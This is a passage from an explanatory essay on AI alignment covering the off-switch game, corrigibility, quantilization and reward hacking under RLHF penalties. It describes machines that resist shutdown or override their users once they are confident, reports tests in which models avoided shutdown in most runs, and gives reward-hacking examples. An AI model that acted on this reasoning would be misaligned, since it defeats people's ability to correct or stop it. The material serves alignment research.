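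Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to them, and it does better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result holds only if the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the interruption would carry no information about the plan, and the robot would have reason to protect itself from lightning.

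Now let the human make the wrong call with probability e, whichever case holds. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. Beyond that point the robot does better by ignoring the human. The same calculation for a plan that the robot considers good with probability p, where p is at least one half, shows that deferring is better as long as the human's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan.

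| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A machine that keeps learning about human preferences will tend to move down this table, and most objections to Russell's proposal start from this tendency.

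Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so a designer can't avoid the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing which plan to propose, and this loss is larger when it has more plans to choose from.

### People who judge badly

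Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler has little idea. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but it isn't sufficient.

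The philosopher Sven Neth thinks misleading answers from users undermine the proposal that a machine must stay uncertain about its objective. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that may book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches her preferences. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Answers can mislead because communication is noisy, or because people lie about what they want, even to themselves.

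The 1.2% figure holds only if Alice is as likely to err about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, so that the probability of approving a plan worth U is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable person. At β = 5, someone gets 12% of decisions wrong when 10 points are at stake and 45% when only 1 point is. If Alice erred in this way, she would give Rob the wrong answer about 6% of the time, but asking her would still be worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking at once. Because the size of people's errors matters more than their number, a machine could keep deferring to people who often make small mistakes, but not to people who make the same share of mistakes about large matters.

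Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from listening to them. If 2% of answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer as long as Rob can ignore it, and Rob would then book the hotel whatever she said. The usual theorem about the value of information, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off, gives the machine a reason to listen to people but not to obey them.

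Even the machine's reason to listen depends on assumptions about how it reasons. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent has any doubt about its own updating, it can be rational in some situations for it to refuse information.

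One reply is that a machine that overrides a mistaken person may be doing the right thing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a supporting result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that Rob is behaving rationally by its own standards. But whether its behaviour looks reasonable to anyone else depends on its prior, the probabilities it started with. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly, since the machine would defer whenever they got something wrong. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, which may be just as hard.

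Neth's argument removes the guarantee that the machine will defer, but it does not show how often a real machine would refuse. Neth thinks that even one refusal could be too many. In one of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubtful enough about their answers, it goes ahead without asking.

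### A machine that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the robot in the off-switch game can learn about its objective only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference.

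The blogger Scott Alexander explains the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI has three theories of what people want, all of them wrong: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off, which rules out blue. Making the right product would score 1 under whichever theory is true, and a future run by humans would score 0.6. Guessing between the two remaining theories would score 0.5 on average, so the AI prefers being switched off to guessing. But it would do better still by refusing to be switched off, finding out which theory is true and then making the right product. In Alexander's version, it finds out by asking people their favourite colour, and after that it no longer needs them.

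The AI may resist before it finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will one day have all the evidence it needs, it already has a reason to protect itself until then.

Alexander sent the essay to Russell and published Russell's replies along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell said that the AI in the example is certain of something terrible, which could only happen if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the AI would keep asking permission and observing. Russell saw no problem with the AI preferring to keep observing, as long as this is absolutely guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Russell added that an AI whose objective differed from the true one by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they could get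 on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the resources needed to gather it, which can happen well before the AI is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI's average utility function far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge, but even that machine would not let anyone edit the rule, so programmers who had left out a line of code could not add it later.

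Alexander thought the key question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct. That seems right. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction while it is still learning, but once it has learned all it can, people are safe only if it has learned something close to V. Designers therefore still have to solve the value-learning problem. Russell's 99.9% does not help much, because the railway junction example showed that a single wrong score in the wrong place can lose nearly everything. In Russell's favour, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows exactly what people want may lack some fact that people have, which could give it a reason to listen after it has finished learning about values.

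### When the prior leaves out the truth

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could produce the situation that worries Yudkowsky. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. In 10% of machines, a programmer's sign error makes the bad case score +54 instead of −50.

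A faulty machine is still uncertain about the human's preferences and still learns from instructions. But the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing it learns can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which loses the human 2.5 points on average. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so the average over all machines is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

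If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But in a version where the machine can avoid the places where the switch works, the faulty machine does so. Carey concludes that safety should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, because people install an off switch for cases where everything else has failed.

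Russell's answer to Yudkowsky, that the prior should be broad enough to include the truth, also applies here. A machine that allowed for sign errors in its own code would respond to the shutdown order. Carey objects that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers would need shortcuts, and those shortcuts would have to be free of mistakes too.

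The machine also needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, in addition to a broad prior over preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses after a blunder. A machine that assumed people always choose rationally might conclude that the player wanted to lose, and watching more lost games would make it more confident. Russell lists this as an open problem, along with preferences that change over time, conflicts between people, and the danger that a machine will mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

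### From toy games to building houses

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, makes his argument against RLHF. It argues that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful responses, which rewards deception, and that training for highly rated single responses discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff depends on what the user actually wants, so it gains nothing by fooling the user.

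The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps a human build a house whose plan only the human knows. Each correct block earns both of them a point and each wrong one loses a point. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did badly because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the human's next actions and the rewards, then plans from those predictions with a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

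With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm. The simulated human placed or broke 158 blocks instead of the 200 it needed when working alone, and the pair completed more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest.

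This result answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute, at least for this kind of task, and the wall example is a clear case of a machine accepting correction because it was uncertain. The experiment doesn't test the objections about deference, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior matched the truth well, and the assistant had no off switch to disable. Yudkowsky had already conceded to Russell, in Alexander's essay, that people know how to train systems to pursue crisp goals in artificial environments that the programmers fully understand, and the game is such an environment. Language models work in a far less orderly world. Laidlaw and colleagues envisage using assistance games in place of RLHF to train such models, but their experiments cover only building.

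### Correcting errors in time

The debate about fully updated deference is mostly about the end point of the machine's learning. Grace has suggested looking instead at how fast people correct errors compared with how fast AI gains influence. Unless AI takes over abruptly, people can go on modifying systems, changing their roles and building new ones.

Suppose that AI's influence doubles every year, and that the harm it does is proportional to its influence multiplied by its remaining error. If people remove two-thirds of the remaining error each year, the harm shrinks by a third annually. If they remove only one-third, it grows by a third. A defender of assistance games can argue that the machine only needs to defer until people have improved its prior. But the machine may refuse to let people change its prior, in which case correction stops.

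That possibility makes a different kind of deference, called corrigibility, attractive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out their conditions: the system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. A machine in an assistance game accepts correction because it learns from the correction, whereas a corrigible machine would accept it even if it were certain that its programmers were wrong.

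Nobody has found an easy way to give a maximiser this property. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under a few assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to keep it from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will press the button itself. An older idea is to compensate the machine for shutting down with exactly the utility it expects to lose. Carey found this brittle, because the slightest benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the machine avoid it.

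Thornley himself proposes training agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but will not act to get more. It doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, with nearly ideal results on their own measures. Thorstad objects that these agents can collect less than ordinary ones. If a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers two, an ordinary agent chooses the longer game, while one of Thornley's agents picks between them at random and averages 1.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer game could offer any number of coins.

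Thorstad also doubts that the theorem covers the cases that matter, because it describes an agent deciding about its button when nobody has asked it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also object to defying one. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The point about evidence repeats the assistance-game argument and has the same weakness, because a machine that is confident enough in its own judgement will discount the request.

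### Testing deference as capability grows

The best-known experiments so far test whether models resist shutdown, but not whether uncertainty about their objective changes this. As Thorstad reports, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the team explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Unclear instructions probably explain much of this behaviour. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and the experiment did not vary how sure the models were about what people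 wanted.

Testing Russell's proposal would require a series of increasingly capable machines that learn their objective from people. The experimenters would leave the true objective out of each machine's prior, as in Carey's example, give the machine other ways to learn about its users, and make the off switch easy to avoid. A person with a known error rate would then order the machine to stop. If uncertainty is the only reason for deference, the off-switch game predicts that the machines will start to resist at about the point where they trust their plan more than the person's judgement. If they kept obeying well past that point, and built successors that did the same, something other than uncertainty would have to explain it, and there would be much better reason to expect deference to last. Weaker machines can't provide this evidence, because they are unsure enough to defer whether or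 not uncertainty is the only reason.

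## The view that the maximising step should be weakened

Russell's proposal keeps the maximiser but makes it uncertain about its objective. Other researchers expect U to be somewhat wrong whatever anyone does, so they would rather make the machine search less hard for a high score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a gap between U and V is certain. Developers can't write down everything they intend. Even if they could, training would not produce a system that satisfies the objective exactly, because a finite network can't represent every function, a finite dataset misrepresents the world, and training stops before it finds the best network. Nobody can predict how much optimisation pressure it takes before further gains on U become losses on V. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Cross and colleagues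 also favour designs that limit optimisation pressure over reliance on training alone. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* goes further. It aims to prevent any powerful AI from optimising any objective, because theorists have disagreed for centuries about what welfare is.

### Settling for good enough

The oldest idea of this kind is satisficing, which means accepting any option whose score clears a threshold. At the railway junction, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 would accept three of the four settings, which U scores at 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0. The setting that scores 1.0 causes the crash. A threshold removes only options with low scores, so it doesn't remove the dangerous ones, which U scores too highly.

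The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an online post, one participant expected a satisficer to choose 20 paperclips for certain over a 90% chance of an astronomical number of them. Another replied that the gamble's expected utility also meets the threshold, so the satisficer could just as easily gamble. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to gather resources for it, since that is often a simple way to meet a threshold, and the maximiser might continue after the threshold has been met.

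*The SatisfIA project* tries to avoid this by designing agents that have no score to maximise. Each agent receives an aspiration to fulfil and uses separate safety criteria to choose among the ways of fulfilling it. Its safety then depends heavily on people getting those criteria right.

### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a competent person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected U and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of those at random, in proportion to D. At q = 1 it samples from D, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that have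 nonzero probability under D.

The remaining probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer has to multiply them by 1/q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which U may miss completely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

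Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the harms are.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, two of which are disasters that would each do 1,000 units of harm. The person's expected harm is 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten plans with the highest scores under U. If U wrongly ranks both disasters in the top ten, the quantilizer picks one of them 20% of the time, and its expected harm is 200, exactly 100 times the person's. If either disaster has the highest score, a maximiser always picks it and does 1,000 units of harm.

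No rule with the same guarantee can score higher on U than quantilization. If a rule gave some action more probability than D(a)/q, a harm that came only from that action would break the guarantee. The best rule therefore starts with the highest-scoring actions and gives each one probability D(a)/q until the total reaches 1, which is what quantilization does. Changing q therefore gives the best available trade-offs between U and guaranteed safety, as *when to use quantilization* points out.

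The drawback is that the machine gives up the best options. Suppose that, under the base distribution, U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the expected harm is 0.001 on the same scale.

| q | Average U | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
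| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to U than the one before, while the possible harm grows tenfold. An operator who measured only U would see an improvement at every step down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger of a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until a failure that may be sudden. To set q well, someone has to estimate the base distribution's expected harm, which U leaves out.

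### Where the guarantee runs out

Limiting harm to a hundred times that of the base distribution is reassuring only if the base distribution's harm is tiny. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but people do a good deal of harm, and a machine with new abilities will face choices no person has faced.

The guarantee also assumes that U leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers cases where U leaves out benefits too. Suppose ordinary actions often have enormous side effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out. The base distribution then looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer might keep the actions with bad side effects and discard those with good ones. Carey proves that if the hidden effects have no limit in either direction,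 only straightforward imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but its proxy reward measured how far it leaned. A standard reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car between hills and a pinball game. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it predicted poorly where the method would help.

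*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result that doesn't require human demonstrations. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays in it. If one state in 10,000 gives a false reward, the threshold is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent loses little true reward on average as long as false rewards are rare and accurate high rewards are common.

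Chaining many choices quickly weakens the guarantee. Suppose an assistant writes a message one word at a time. At each step the base distribution offers two equally likely words and the assistant takes the one that scores higher, so q is 0.5. No single step can more than double a word's probability, but after 20 words the assistant has made one particular message 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely. Three choices in a row at q = 0.01 have about the same effect. Ranking whole messages and quantilizing once would restore the original limit, but would give the assistant much less freedom to improve the message.

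A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If building one is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely. This helps less if the base distribution describes AI developers, whose work is building strong optimisers. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that quantilizers are among the decision rules that tend to seek power, so choosing randomly among high-scoring options isn't safe in itself, and the safety has to come from the base distribution.

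### The penalty developers use

The penalty for drifting that RLHF usually includes is a looser version of the same idea. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers train it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(P ‖ Q)

P is the model in training, Q is usually the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two models distribute their probabilities over responses:

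KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the original would rarely give.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), about 4.6, from its base distribution. But a model with the same divergence may make some responses millions of times more likely, because KL is an average and rare responses contribute little to it. Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the best, is closer to quantilizing. A response can be picked only if it is one of the N, so no response becomes more than N times as likely. *explained simply quantilizers* links quantilization to both methods.

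The penalty is only as good as the model it refers to, and that model began by imitating people's writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) shows that in a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take. It therefore gives those actions some probability, especially if they follow a simple pattern. An optimiser can exploit this by behaving normally until something unprecedented happens, then switching to a strategy that maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total penalty depends on the length of the program needed to describe the switch and the strategy. If the description adds 1,000 bits, the penalty is about 700 over the machine's whole lifetime, which an allowance of 0.01 per action would cover after 70,000 actions.

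More training data barely helps, because simple things that have never happened before keep occurring. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, but Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited the same weakness. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They suggest replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when uncertain. In theory this solves the problem, but nobody has a practical version yet.

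### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a failure that occurs even when the starting model is harmless. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where X is the reward model's error, and ask how common very large errors are. If errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, the probability of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows. If they are heavy-tailed, it falls more slowly, so extreme errors are more common.

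Suppose the probability that the starting model's error exceeds t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. A trained model copies the starting model, except that with probability 10/t it gives a response whose error exceeds t. This adds about 10 or more to its average reward, whatever t is, but the penalty depends on the tail.

| Error size t | How often the model exploits it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
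|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 response in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 response in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model can keep a fixed gain in U, even one of 1,000 or a million, while its penalty shrinks towards zero. People get almost nothing from this, because nearly all of the model's responses are the same as before. "Catastrophic" here means that V ends up no better than it would without any optimisation, which is much milder than the disasters Yudkowsky describes.

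A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a response at most 100 times likelier, so it couldn't match the model in the first row, which makes the overrated responses ten million times likelier. But a smaller q would not make a heavy-tailed U a useful guide to V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of V and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the minimum score for accepting a response eventually brings average V back to the average over all responses, because the top responses score highly due to their errors.

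If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, relaxing the penalty lets V grow without limit. Real reward models seem closer to this case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a language model with an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of responses would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 and required a KL of about 13.

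Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose V follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with large errors in their favour, and V again ends up no better than average, even though all the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

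Developers could cap the reward, which removes its extreme values. This is harmless in some tasks but not in others. A trading system with capped rewards and losses, for example, would treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one if both exceeded the cap.

### Penalising where a policy ends up

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward, by some amount r, in the situations that a base policy encounters. This definition reflects how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer, for example, might reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed on a road, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the cars blocked an on-ramp so that the motorway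 would flow freely, and the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

They make two changes to the usual penalty. It compares how often each policy visits each situation, since small differences in behaviour can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which rises much faster when a policy favours something the base policy rarely does. They prove that

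true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both improvements in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward improves by at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, the guarantee is gone, and the true reward may have fallen.

The table gives the true reward in four of their tests (higher is better). The language-model test used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and in that test the two changes reduce to switching from KL to χ².

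| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Each of the penalties prevents the worst results. The new one does much better on glucose, but only slightly better for the language model. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method. A developer who can't observe the true reward would struggle to find that strength.

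*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) strengthens the earlier guarantees by training a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. The guarantee covers only situations that the base policy sometimes visits, because a correlation in those situations provides no information about others.

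In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address heavy tails with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1 it becomes KL, and at order 2 it is a simple function of χ². At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely, and a quantilizer caps that factor at 1/q. Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi penalties limit the reward a policy can gain from a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, where KL can fail. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy and the true reward in closer agreement.

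### The pull back towards maximising

The main objection to all these methods is that weaker optimisation gives up some of the results builders want. In the pandemic simulation, even the new penalty recovered only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. A company that limits its systems may lose customers to one that doesn't, and even a company with no rivals would be tempted to optimise a little harder.

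Some developers have already dropped the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts that did so, one of them on the grounds that a model should be free to move far from its starting point if it reasons better. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that part of the reason for dropping it is that the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty also permits large, damaging changes. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a mathematics model's performance quickly deteriorated when it was trained with a penalty towards its original version.

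One reply is that a sensible builder has selfish reasons to limit optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the true improvement a given amount of human feedback can support grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, whose logarithm is about 12.6. On the simplest reading of the formula, allowing a KL divergence above that brings no further improvement, and supporting twice as much would take 90 billion comparisons. This gives builders a reason to limit optimisation only if the damage shows up in something they measure and care about, so it gives them no reason to avoid harm that falls on other people or appears years later.

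Another reply is to improve the reward, so that hard optimisation does less damage. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the harm from a bad proxy but doesn't repair it. At least one of the training efforts that dropped the penalty used rule-based rewards, which may leave less room for error than a learned model of human preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate, so that the model can move further from its starting point. These are good reasons to relax a crude penalty, but they again depend on getting U nearly right, which defenders of weaker optimisation doubt is possible.

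Maier and colleagues want optimisation limited on principle, and the limit would have to bind competitors as well. Theirs seems to be the only reply that deals with competition directly, though outsiders can't easily check how hard a company has optimised a model. Taylor's more modest proposal suits tasks where an unusually good human-like plan is enough. MIRI presents it as a tool for limited optimisation that still needs work.

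### How much optimisation harm requires

Carlsmith's contrast between paperclips and slightly distorted ideals suggests that whether harm requires extreme optimisation depends on the machine's goal. A weaker search would do little to make a paperclip maximiser safer, but it might keep a machine that has learned nearly the right values behaving well.

It is also unclear whether a very capable machine could pursue its goals mildly. On the usual account, any very intelligent agent that wants something will optimise for it to an extreme. Carlsmith suspects that this account overlooks some way in which desires can differ even between equally powerful agents. People seem to have a rough idea of what it means not to push something too far, and perhaps they could build that into a machine. Quantilization makes one version of this idea precise by measuring how far a machine departs from what a trusted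 person might do.

Carlsmith also asks why anyone would want a less optimised outcome, since it seems to be worse by definition. If a machine's U equals V, there is no good reason to want one, and limiting the optimisation only loses value. The case for accepting that loss depends on how likely U is to be wrong, and on whether its errors concern options that only a hard search would find.

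## The view that advanced AI will not have this structure

Russell's uncertain machine and Taylor's quantilizer both contain a score and a procedure that uses it to choose. A trained language model is a network that generates text from text, and its developers have not built in a ranking of outcomes for another part of the system to use. Some researchers therefore expect advanced AI to lack the structure of the standard model. Others think a sufficiently capable system will acquire that structure even if its developers did not build it in.

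### What coherence arguments establish

The usual reason for expecting a utility function is that agents without one seem to accept losses that gain them nothing. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and three pence less. A machine much cleverer than people would presumably fix any such mistake that people could notice. Researchers call this kind of argument a coherence argument. Its conclusion is that people should think of such a machine as maximising expected utility, and that the dangers of maximisers follow.

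Rohin Shah, who set out the ambitious version of value learning, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a function over complete histories that awards 1 point whenever the machine does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets the highest possible score. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximiser, and nobody can trick it out of money, because it never trades. Shah wanted to know whether a machine is goal-directed, meaning roughly that it consistently acts to make certain outcomes more likely, and coherence arguments don't answer that question.

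Shah also argued that if AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous even in a world without chance, where the machine can predict everything. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern gambles, so in that world their theorem requires little more than that a machine which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Shah's point was that it would be strange if human extinction followed from such a weak requirement.

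The point also limits the argument from value fragility. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. This function is slightly wrong, and the worst result of maximising it is a stubbed toe. Yudkowsky's examples involve a special class of functions that are wrong about a broad question, such as whether experiences should reflect reality.

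*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that coherence pushes machines towards having goals, even if it doesn't prove that they have them.

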